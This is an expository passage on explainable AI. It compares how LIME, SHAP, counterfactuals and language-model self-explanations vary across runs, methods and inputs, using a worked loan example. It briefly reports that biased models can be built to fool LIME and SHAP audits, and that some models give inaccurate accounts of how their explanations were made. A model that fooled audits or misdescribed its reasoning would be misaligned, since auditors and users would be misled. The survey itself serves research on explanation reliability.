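# Consistency of AI explanations across inputs, users and contexts

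## Explanation methods and the senses of consistency

A machine-learning model is a program that takes an input, such as a loan application, a scan or a question, and returns an output, such as a credit score, a diagnosis or an answer. Training on data produces the rule that connects input to output, and in a large model this rule consists of millions or billions of numbers that no person could read as a reason. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply the reasons. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of how researchers test explanations, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation broadly as a presentation of some part of a model's reasoning, workings or behaviour in terms that people can understand.

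Explanations of the same AI output often differ. The same software can rank a different factor first when it is run again, different methods can disagree, and a bank may give a customer one explanation and its auditor another. People call all of these inconsistency, but whether a difference is a fault or harmless depends largely on what changed between the explanations.

### A loan decision

A small invented case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a bank scores applicants with this formula and lends to anyone who reaches 60:

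score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years employed

Income and debt are in thousands. Ana has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 6 years in work, so she scores 60 − 36 + 24 = 48 and the bank refuses her. The average applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 5 years in work, and scores 70. The formula is simple enough that anyone can check an explanation of Ana's refusal against it, which is rarely possible with a real model.

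### Four kinds of explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. The software makes many altered copies of the input (a sentence with some words missing, for example), runs the model on each, and fits a much simpler model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The simple model's weights are the explanation, and they describe the complicated model only near that input. If the copies vary Ana's raw figures, the fit recovers the bank's own weights: 2 for income, −3 for debt and 4 for each year employed.

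SHAP also gives every feature a number, but this number is the feature's share of the difference between the model's average output and its output in the case being explained. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. To find a feature's share, SHAP measures how far the output moves when the feature takes its value in that case. The size of the move can depend on which other features have already been set, so SHAP averages it over the possible subsets of the others. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so much of the software relies on random samples. Ana's case needs no sampling because the model is a weighted sum of independent features, where each feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the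 average: 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 for income, −3 × (12 − 10) = −6 for debt and 4 × (6 − 5) = +4 for years employed. These add up to −22, the difference between the average output of 70 and Ana's 48.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it as something a refused applicant could act on without learning how the model works. Ana is 12 points short and has three simple ways to make them up: earn 6 thousand more, owe 4 thousand less, or work 3 more years. Wachter and colleagues held that an ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but they recognized that this requires a measure of distance and that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the nearest one. In Ana's case, years of work and amounts of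 debt have no common unit, so the formula alone is not enough to determine which change is smallest.

Self-explanations are accounts that a language model writes of its own answers. They are easy to produce and read, and Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) point out in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* that they come in whatever style the user requests. They have a weaker basis than LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches, which run calculations on the model, because a self-explanation is just another of the model's outputs. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the process that generates the answer also generates the explanation, with no information about how the answer came about. If a chatbot had refused Ana and written that her debts were too high for her income, that explanation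 might be accurate, but its fluency would not be evidence of its accuracy.

### What can change between two explanations

An explanation depends on six things: the model, the input, the explanation method, the random seed (the number that determines the software's random choices), the recipient, and the context, which includes the purpose of the request and the wording of any prompt. Each kind of consistency specifies what should happen to the explanation when one or two of these vary.

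| Kind of consistency | What changes | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | the random seed | the two explanations |
| Agreement | the explanation method | the two explanations |
| Stability | the input, slightly | the two explanations, approximately |
| Cross-case consistency | the input | what the explanation of one case implies, and what the model does in another |
| Compatibility | the recipient or the context | each explanation and the one decision; the wording and content may differ |

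Repeatability seems like a minimal requirement, but common explanation software lacks it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a refused borrower, Alice, whose case comes from a standard German credit dataset. One run of SHAP gave the three leading factors as the size of the loan, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration. A second run, on the same trained model and the same application, gave her savings, her checking account and her credit history. The model was highly confident in its refusal both times. The explanations differed because the software had drawn a different random sample of other applicants to compare her with. With language models, the same prompt can also produce a different answer on a second run, in which case a different explanation may be correct.

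Explanation methods can disagree even without randomness. Ranking Ana's features by LIME weight puts years employed first, at 4 points a year, while ranking them by SHAP value puts income first, at −20 points. Both rankings follow correctly from the bank's formula, because a LIME weight is the number of points per unit of a feature, and a SHAP value is the number of points by which Ana differs from the average applicant on that feature. A reader who takes both as rankings of "what mattered most" will wrongly see a contradiction.

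An applicant who earns 31 and is otherwise identical to Ana illustrates stability. His score is 50, and the SHAP value for his income is −18. The explanation has changed about as little as the input. If it had instead listed debt first for him, something would be wrong with the method, since the formula treats the two applicants almost alike. Stability is a sensible requirement only where the model responds in nearly the same way to both inputs. If a model's behaviour changes sharply between similar inputs, its explanations should too, and measures of stability have to allow for this.

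Cross-case consistency compares an explanation with the system's behaviour on other cases, rather than with a second explanation. If the bank tells Ana that owing 4 less would have been enough, this implies that an applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 8 and 6 years in work will get the loan, and she does, with exactly 60. Language models do not always behave as their explanations imply. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were swapped. Rerunning the first dilemma would not have exposed this inconsistency, because the model could have stated the same principle every time.

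Compatibility is the loosest requirement. The bank could tell Ana that her debt counted against her and tell her financial adviser that her income did, and both statements would be true of the same refusal. It could also compare her with a different applicant and get different SHAP values without stating anything false. But it could not tell Ana that her income counted against her and tell a regulator that income played no part in the score.

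### One word, several meanings

Research papers do not use these names uniformly, and their use of "consistency" varies the most. Nauta and colleagues use it only for the requirement that identical inputs have identical explanations, and use "continuity" for the requirement that similar inputs have similar ones. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 papers that propose measures of explanation quality, make nearly the same division, defining consistency as stability across repeated evaluations and continuity as similarity across similar cases. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) follows this usage, measuring consistency by recomputing an explanation with different seeds and averaging the similarity of the results. So does *ConceptSMILE* (2026), which applies the word to repeated runs on one unchanged medical image.

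Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), who are US Food and Drug Administration staff, instead define consistency in *Evaluating Explainability* as similarity of explanations under small changes to the input, and give "stability" and "robustness" as synonyms. They tested a model that finds lesions in synthetic mammograms, using heatmaps to mark the regions behind each finding. When they lowered the radiation dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps shifted noticeably even though the model's accuracy held steady. A heatmap method with no random step automatically passes Nauta and colleagues' test of determinism, but it can still fail Lago and colleagues' test when a patient moves. A buyer who reads "consistent explanations" on a data sheet therefore cannot tell which sense is meant.

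Researchers also disagree about whether explanations should stay the same when the model changes. Nauta and colleagues include "implementation invariance" under consistency, meaning that two models that respond identically to every possible input should have identical explanations, however differently they are built. Dembinsky and colleagues leave this out of their definition because different models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning. Each side seems right about a different sort of method. LIME uses only inputs and outputs, so if two models match on every possible input, any difference between their LIME explanations must come from chance or from the settings. But a method that reports on a model's internal workings should give different explanations if those workings differ. There is even less reason to expect identical explanations from two models that merely agree about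 Ana, since they may disagree about the next applicant.

Lundberg and Lee had already used "consistency" for a different property. Under their consistency axiom, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the output as before, regardless of the other features, its attribution must not fall. If the bank raised the weight on years employed from 4 to 5, Ana's attribution of +4 for that feature could not fall, and it in fact rises to +5. SHAP satisfies the axiom by construction. Alice's case does not conflict with this, because the axiom applies to exact values and her two explanations were estimated from samples.

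### Faithfulness

Suppose the bank sends everyone it refuses the same sentence: "Your application did not meet our lending criteria." A rerun produces the same sentence, and Ana's neighbour and the auditor get it too. The explanation is perfect by the tests of repeatability and stability, but it is useless because it would read the same if the bank had never looked at Ana's debts.

It lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Nauta and colleagues call this "correctness", and many others call it "fidelity". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to separate faithfulness from an explanation's other virtues and to treat it as a matter of degree, because an all-or-nothing standard may be impossible to meet. Ribeiro and colleagues had made a similar point about LIME, that unless an explanation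 describes the model completely, it can at best be faithful near the case it explains.

Plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, is the property most easily confused with faithfulness. The standard example involves saliency maps, the heatmaps that mark the pixels supposedly behind an image model's output. Nauta and colleagues recount work by Adebayo and colleagues in which some of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a model. An outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird", but an edge detector would draw the same outline whatever the model had learned.

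A direct way to check faithfulness is to change a feature and observe the output. Giving Ana the average income raises her score by 20, to 68. Giving her the average debt instead raises it by 6, and giving her the average number of years lowers it by 4. The SHAP values pass this check exactly, as they must for a weighted sum. The check is much less reliable with language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may still assign a sentiment to a text after every word that expresses sentiment has been removed, and that altered text can look so unnatural that the model refuses to answer. A failed check might therefore be due to a flaw in the test rather than in the explanation.

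Mayne and colleagues reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. They had other language models act as observers and predict the answers of 18 models on 7,000 related cases, with and without the self-explanation, then measured the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removed. (An observer whose accuracy rises from 70% to 76% makes 24 errors per 100 cases instead of 30, a gain of 20%.) Gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Self-explanations therefore carry more information than the theoretical objections would suggest, although most of the observers' errors remained. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every observer to the wrong prediction.

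Whether bigger models do better depends on the test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input to reverse their own prediction, and found that success rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found a steady rise within one family of open models but no clear trend among the commercial ones. The difference between the tasks is enough to explain this. To reverse its prediction, a model only has to locate its decision boundary at a single point of its own choosing, whereas the observers in Mayne and colleagues' study had to predict the model's answers to cases drawn from real data.

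Consistency and faithfulness can also conflict. A system that picked one of Ana's three counterfactuals at random would fail any test of repeatability, but everything it told her would be true. Conversely, Hwang and colleagues tried to make SHAP more consistent by replacing the random sample of comparison applicants with a small set of typical ones, found by a clustering algorithm. This reduced the variation between runs, but the explanations could diverge sharply from those obtained using the full training data as the comparison. The clustered version estimates contributions relative to a different, compressed population, so it partly measures something else.

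## One decision explained several times: repeated runs, changed prompts and rival methods

### Why LIME changes from run to run

Suppose the bank wants LIME to explain the yes-or-no decision to refuse Ana, rather than her score. With her current debt and years in work, the decision switches from no to yes at an income of 36. To keep the arithmetic short, let LIME vary only her income, make four altered copies of her application (the real software makes thousands) and count them all equally.

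The software draws four incomes at random near 30, runs the bank's rule on each copy, records 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and fits a straight line to the results. The slope is the explanation. If the draw produces incomes of 26, 30, 34 and 38, only the last copy gets the loan and the slope is 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points of approval per extra thousand earned. If the draw produces 24, 28, 32 and 35, the bank refuses all four and the slope is zero, so income appears irrelevant even though a higher income would have reversed the decision.

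The explanation varies when the model bends or jumps inside the area from which the software draws its copies. Ana's score doesn't have this problem, because points on a straight line give the same slope wherever they fall. LIME also usually reports only a few features, and if two of them have nearly equal weights, a small change in the fit can swap one for the other. *S-LIME* (2021) shows that LASSO, a standard procedure for choosing which features to keep, can be unstable even when the model is a simple weighted sum.

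This matters much more in some cases than in others. *S-LIME* reports that only three features were selected consistently across 100 runs on a single breast-cancer case. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues built a model to mimic COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. LIME kept selecting the same five features over 50 runs, including race and age. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs and compared the rankings of the ten most important regions. The average agreement was 0.889 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A user who has run LIME only once cannot tell whether another run would give a similar explanation.

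SHAP is often more consistent than LIME across repeated runs. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and explained the same 120 predictions several times. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than SHAP, although Patel did not give the two methods the same amount of computation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP values barely changed between runs on two datasets. With seven features, there are only 128 subsets to average over, so the software can use all of them instead of sampling them at random. The choice of comparison group can still be random, and that choice reversed the explanation of Alice's loan refusal.

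Patel used these repeats to measure a noise floor, the amount an explanation changes when only the seed changes. In the main experiment, Patel grouped people's ages into bands before giving them to the model and tested whether the explanations changed. In four of six versions of the experiment, LIME's weight for age changed no more than it did when Patel simply ran LIME again. Without the noise floor, a reader would have attributed these changes to the age bands. Any study that finds that explanations differ between applicants, prompts or groups of users should include the same control.

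### What a fixed seed does

The quickest way to make LIME repeatable is to fix the seed, so that the software draws the same copies every time. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends either this or a sampling procedure with no randomness, but adds that explanations should ideally be almost the same whatever the sample. Fixing the seed doesn't make the explanation any less dependent on the sample. If the bank happened to fix the seed behind the second draw above, it would tell Ana on every run that her income was irrelevant. (It could also try several seeds and keep the one whose explanation it preferred, a problem discussed in a later section.) *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) sets the more useful standard that explanations from separate calls, each with its own random draw, should be statistically equal.

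Drawing more copies reduces the variation. The random error in a fitted weight shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so halving the error takes four times as many. Each copy requires one run of the model. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that these runs take up most of the time an explanation needs, and that using fewer to save time makes repeated explanations less alike. Nobody knows in advance how many copies will be enough, so *S-LIME* adds them until a statistical criterion indicates that the selection of features is stable.

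Even with unlimited copies, users would still have to choose how far the copies should range from the case. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They used three of eight features to divide the cases into six regions, and gave each region its own rule, in which only three features mattered. They then ran LIME 100 times on a case from each region. In several regions, LIME mostly picked the features that divided the regions and missed those that decided the case. When they shrank the range to a tenth of the default for one of these cases, LIME found the right three features. Averaging more runs at the default range would have made the explanation more precise, but it would still have described the wider surroundings.

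### Asking a language model in different ways

With self-explanations, the wording of the request is another arbitrary choice. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, studied the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as two shop listings for one camera. They gave ten datasets to ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. For each pair of records, the model had to give its answer, a score for how much each field contributed, and an altered version of the records that would reverse the answer. One prompt asked only for these, a second asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third included ten solved examples with explanations.

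Teofili and colleagues compared the rankings of fields with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6 between prompts, so two of its rankings put about 80% of the pairs of fields in the same order on average, if there were no ties. Claude and Llama often scored between 0 and 0.5. A score of 0 means that two rankings agree on half the pairs, as two shuffled lists would on average.

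For the counterfactuals, they measured how much wording two answers shared. Similarity was high in some cases and low in others, but this measure is harder to interpret. Each counterfactual is the original pair of records with one or a few values altered, so two answers can share most of their words and still change different fields. Low similarity is not necessarily a fault either, since Ana's three counterfactuals were different and all true.

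They also checked whether a model's two kinds of explanation agreed, by calculating what share of the total contribution score fell on the fields that the counterfactual changed. Averaged over the datasets, the share ranged from 0.06 to 0.78 depending on the model and the prompt. When the models scored single words instead of whole fields, it never exceeded 0.25. But correct explanations can also score low. The sizes of Ana's SHAP values are 20 for income, 6 for debt and 4 for years employed, which total 30. The true counterfactual "owe 4 thousand less" changes only debt, so it scores 6/30, or 0.2. The one about years employed scores 4/30, or 0.13. Changing a feature can be enough to get Ana the loan even if that feature contributes little to the gap between her and the average applicant.

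The clearest evidence against the self-explanations comes from a direct test, in which Teofili and colleagues made the changes that the models had proposed and asked for a new answer. When the changes were to whole fields, only 63% to 81% of the counterfactuals reversed the answer, depending on the model and prompt. Counterfactuals from CERTA, which searches for them by altering the records and querying the model, always reversed the answer. Removing the fields to which the models gave high contribution scores also reduced performance less than removing those scored highly by methods that query the model. So at least part of the variation between prompts is error, rather than a choice among several true explanations.

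The models' descriptions of their own methods were no more reliable. Teofili and colleagues asked each model, on 20 pairs of records, how it had calculated its scores. ChatGPT-5's answers mostly described running LIME and gave the formulas, but several called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama's answers named a different procedure from one record to the next. Claude's answers described the same rule of thumb all 20 times and said LIME had not been run, yet its rankings were among those that shifted most between prompts.

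Teofili and colleagues' system, ELLMER, collects the fields that explanations cite most often under the three prompts, then tests only those by altering the records. Its results were nearly as good as the full search's, and it used a tenth to a hundredth as much text from the model. ELLMER uses agreement between prompts only to choose which fields to test, and relies on the tests to establish which ones matter.

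### When the request changes the decision

Comparing prompts is complicated because Teofili and colleagues asked for the answer and the explanation together in each one. A new prompt could therefore change how the model reached its answer, and two different explanations might both be right, each for its own run.

Asking a model to explain its decision can change the decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 language models choose between pairs of gambles, one of which might be a 70% chance of $100. The prompts asked for the choice alone, the choice with a one-sentence justification, or the choice with a short mathematical justification. They ran each version ten times and compared the choices with those of an ideal agent that always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff. For most models, the one-sentence justification brought the choices closer to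 the ideal, while the mathematical justification often moved them part of the way back. Conversational models shifted more than models trained for mathematical reasoning, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely moved. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it shows that the effect exists but is a poor guide to its size in other tasks.

A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on everything before it, so an explanation written before the choice can affect that choice. An explanation written afterwards cannot, but the instruction to explain still can. Ge and colleagues did not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the instruction. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite other studies in which asking for explanations lowered accuracy, as did merely adding the words "Please answer this question".

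This makes it hard to audit a decision afterwards. Suppose a chatbot refuses Ana's application without giving reasons, and an auditor resubmits it with a request to explain. The auditor gets an explanation of a new decision, made under a different prompt, and the new decision may not be a refusal. The auditor could instead show the model its original answer and ask it to explain that. This keeps the decision fixed, but the model could also justify a wrong answer if shown one. LIME and SHAP avoid the problem because they query the model without altering the prediction they explain.

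### Measuring disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. Most judged disagreement by whether two explanations listed the same top five to ten features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. All but one thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers the methods assign to features, because methods such as LIME and SHAP use different scales.

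Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures. Suppose another lender's model also uses age, and two methods explain one of its refusals. The first ranks the features in the order income, debt, age, years employed. The second ranks them in the order income, years employed, debt, age. Both count income against the applicant, but the first counts debt against him and the second counts it in his favour. The first four measures below use the top three features, and the last two use all four.

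| Measure | What it counts | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features on both lists | income and debt: 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | shared features in the same position | income: 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | shared features with the same direction | income: 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | shared features with the same position and direction | income: 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 4 of 6 pairs: 2/3 |
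| Rank correlation | similarity of the whole rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.4 |

The same two explanations thus agree by two thirds or one third, depending on the measure. Agreement scores also have to be compared with chance. Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features for the COMPAS data. Any two lists of five from seven share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

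They then compared six methods on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. To limit the effect of random sampling, they gave the methods that rely on it enough samples for the explanations to settle, but the six methods still disagreed. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. On news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large regions, while two other methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

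In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and industry pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. A third of the reasons they gave were based on the method's theory or publication date, and about another third on how well the explanation matched the participant's intuition. Almost a quarter were based on the belief that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's widely quoted figure, that 86% of responses involved an arbitrary rule or no rule, comes from these 14 people, so it is a rough indication at best.

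Choosing by intuition is the most worrying of these habits because one purpose of an explanation is to expose a model that relies on something it should not. One participant saw that a method gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Someone who preferred whichever explanation looked sensible would have rejected that one.

### Why methods disagree

Most of these disagreements arise because the methods solve different mathematical problems. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace them to five choices that are usually left unstated. Depending on the method, these choices cover what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the case with, what path to follow from that reference to the case, which nearby inputs count as local, and what quantity to pass back through the layers of a neural network.

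Several methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. Integrated gradients, one of the six methods in Krishna and colleagues' comparison, averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the case and multiplies that average by the difference between the two. Ana's score is enough to show how the choice of reference affects the result.

| Method | Question it answers | Income | Debt | Years employed |
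|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or LIME on the raw figures | How many points does one more unit add? | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | How does Ana differ from someone with no income, no debt and no years in work? | +60 | −36 | +24 |
| SHAP, or integrated gradients from the average | How does Ana differ from the average applicant? | −20 | −6 | +4 |

All three rows are correct, but income counts for Ana when the reference is zero and against her when the reference is the average applicant. An interviewee in Krishna and colleagues' study described the same kind of reversal. Bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in the other, which the interviewee called "a clear disagreement". When two explanations have opposite signs, it is worth checking their reference points before concluding that either is wrong.

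The table also explains why the methods in Krishna and colleagues' results fall into groups according to the question they are used to answer. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Methods from different pairs agreed poorly. For a weighted sum like the bank's, SmoothGrad gives exactly the first row of the table, and multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives exactly the second.

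Absence is harder to define when features are related. Suppose older applicants tend to have more years in work, and the bank's formula ignores age. One version of SHAP replaces the absent features with values from other applicants, whatever the values of the present ones, and gives age a value of zero. Another version calculates the expected score given the known features. Learning that an applicant is young lowers the expected years in work and therefore the expected score, so this version gives age a share of the result. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions coincide only when the features are independent. A regulator who wants to know whether the formula uses age needs the first version, while one worried that years in work stands in for age needs something closer to the second.

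Methods also differ in how they divide an effect that features produce together. *GRANITE* (2026) treats this as a source of disagreement, along with how methods handle absent features. If a bank adds 10 points only for applicants with both a steady job and a clean record, SHAP credits each feature with 5. A method that removes one feature at a time credits each with 10, because removing either loses the whole bonus. Changing the settings of a single method can cause similar disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, cites earlier work in which researchers covered parts of a picture with a grey square and recorded how the output changed. The area that appeared important shifted with the size of the square.

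Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, and cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements at once. This is right about methods in general, but a person with a particular question can often tell which explanation answers it. If Ana asks what another thousand of income would do for her score, the answer is 2 points, and −20 is the answer to a different question. Explanations can also disagree because of flaws in the computation, such as a poor approximation or too few samples. Stating the question first makes it possible to distinguish these flaws from differences in what the explanations measure.

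### Whether agreement shows that an explanation is right

If disagreement between methods is so often harmless, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) borrow an argument for relying on agreement from the philosophy of science, where a result gains credibility when several different methods reach it. Applied to explanations, the argument assumes that the methods are meant to identify the same fact, that they tend to go wrong in different ways, and that they would have given other explanations if the model or the case had been different. If all three assumptions hold, the methods are unlikely to agree on something false.

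Schuster and Boge call the property they want explanatory robustness. In simplified notation, two methods E₁ and E₂ that explain the same case z must satisfy

distance(E₁(z), φ(E₂(z))) < ε

where φ translates the second method's output into the terms of the first and ε is the tolerance. For clearly different cases or models, the distance must instead be large, although Schuster and Boge allow exceptions because different cases sometimes deserve the same explanation.

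The premise that the methods are meant to identify the same fact depends on the translation φ. In Ana's case, multiplying each LIME weight by her distance from the average gives the SHAP value, so the two methods agree perfectly once translated. A more complicated model may have no such translation, and Schuster and Boge's suggestion that one can usually be found seems optimistic. Without one, even methods that work perfectly may disagree, so disagreement cannot show that an explanation is false.

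The weakest premise is that the methods' errors are independent. Suppose two methods are each wrong in about 30% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 9% of cases, and they would rarely make the same mistake. If they always fail together, both are wrong in 30% of cases and the second method adds no evidence. LIME and SHAP are close to this second case in one important respect, because both query the model with artificial inputs that may resemble no real applicant. Patel recalls work by Slack and colleagues showing that this makes it possible to build a biased model that looks harmless to both methods. The correlation of 0.90 between LIME and SHAP on photographs is therefore weaker evidence than the same correlation between two unrelated methods would be.

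Researchers can test whether a method gives different explanations for different models. Adebayo and colleagues made heatmaps for untrained networks with random weights, and many closely resembled the heatmaps of trained networks. Two methods that produce such heatmaps would agree with each other on nearly every picture, whatever the network had learned. Schuster and Boge therefore count agreement between methods only if each method gives similar explanations for similar cases and models, and different explanations for different ones. The bank's standard refusal sentence would meet the first requirement but not the second.

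These criteria are useful for ruling out bad evidence but less useful for supporting a good explanation. Schuster and Boge leave the tolerances to be set in each context, so the same pair of explanations can pass or fail depending on who sets them. They also acknowledge that the studies they cite show only that failing the criteria damages trust. Researchers still need to test, on models where the correct explanation is known, whether explanations that pass are more likely to be correct.

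Their claim that consistency is generally the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy is too strong. Researchers can test a counterfactual by making the change it describes, as Teofili and colleagues did, and can test a list of important features by changing those features. These tests have their own flaws, but they compare the explanation with the model's behaviour, while checking for agreement compares it only with another explanation.

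### Training a model so that its explainers agree

It is also possible to change the model until the methods agree about it. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a penalty for disagreement to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total penalty = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two explanation methods

When λ is zero, training proceeds as usual, and raising λ gives more weight to agreement. The researchers chose the gradient and integrated gradients as the two methods because the explanations must be differentiable for training. They tested small neural networks on three datasets, which covered bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity.

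Agreement rose, even between methods not used in training. On the housing data, with λ at 0.5, the share of feature pairs that the two methods used in training ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For LIME and SmoothGrad, which were not used in training, it rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on the electricity data, and the networks remained more accurate than a simple linear model on all three datasets.

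Greater agreement is of no use if the explanations have become uninformative, so Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data and counted how often a method placed one among the five most important features. With the new training, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the electricity data and from 43.1% to under 1% for SmoothGrad on the marketing data. These results rule out the possibility that the methods reached agreement by all picking out noise, but they don't show that the methods rank the real features correctly.

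Agreement rose partly because the networks became simpler. Their outputs moved closer to those of a linear model as λ rose, and a short explanation omits less when the model is simple. To that extent the explanations may well have become more accurate, but only about the new network, not the one it replaced. Simplicity was not the whole cause, because agreement hardly improved when Schwarzschild and colleagues used another technique to make networks more nearly linear. One possible reason is that LIME and SHAP can rank features differently even under a linear formula, as they do in Ana's case.

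Training for agreement also weakens agreement as evidence. When two explanation methods match on an ordinary network, nobody has arranged the match. On a network trained to produce it, they would match whether or not the explanations were right, so a buyer would need a separate test of faithfulness. Schwarzschild and colleagues also don't claim that people are better off. They measured only the models and the explanations, and left open whether practitioners would judge these networks any better than ordinary ones.

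## Similar inputs and similar explanations

The applicant who earns 31 instead of Ana's 30 should get nearly the same explanation as she does. To put a number on "nearly", Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, borrowed a measure from calculus. They take an input x, compare its explanation with those of the inputs x′ in a small neighbourhood around it, and look for the largest value of

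‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here E(x) is the explanation written as a list of numbers, and the double bars give the straight-line distance between two lists. The result is the local Lipschitz estimate. A value of 2 means the explanation changes by at most twice as much as the input.

In Ana's case, the SHAP value for income goes from −20 to −18 when her income rises by 1, a ratio of 2. Changing her debt gives a ratio of 3, changing her years in work gives 4, and no combination of changes gives more, so the estimate is 4. The LIME weights are the same for every applicant, so their estimate is 0. Both explanations are correct. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that no single value is ideal and use the estimate only to compare methods. Even that comparison can mislead. LIME does better here only because its weights measure something that is the same for every applicant.

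Their own experiments began with two classifiers on an artificial dataset. LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a linear model, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. Adding faint random noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the predicted probability, but some explanations, including LIME's, changed dramatically. The researchers also searched for a slight alteration to a photograph of a bullmastiff that would change the explanation as much as possible. The two pictures looked the same and the network's confidence went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the heatmaps were very different.

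The results for LIME are hard to interpret because some of the change in its explanations comes from randomness between runs, and dividing by a small distance magnifies it. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.05, then two inputs that are 0.001 apart can show a ratio of about 50 from randomness alone. The paper reports no control for this. The bullmastiff heatmaps came from a gradient method with no random step, so they are better evidence that explanations can change sharply while the prediction stays the same. They don't show whether the method or the network caused the change.

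### A jump that is correct

Suppose a lender rates each applicant from 0 to 1 on income and on repayment history, and takes the lower rating as the score:

f(a, b) = min(a, b)

The gradient explains a score by how fast it would rise with each rating. An applicant with ratings of 0.50 and 0.51 scores 0.50, and the explanation is (1, 0), because only a higher income rating would raise the score. Swapping the two ratings leaves the score at 0.50 but changes the explanation to (0, 1). The inputs are 0.01 × √2 apart and the explanations are √2 apart, so the ratio is 100. With ratings of 0.500 and 0.501 the ratio would be 1,000, and it grows without limit as the two ratings get closer.

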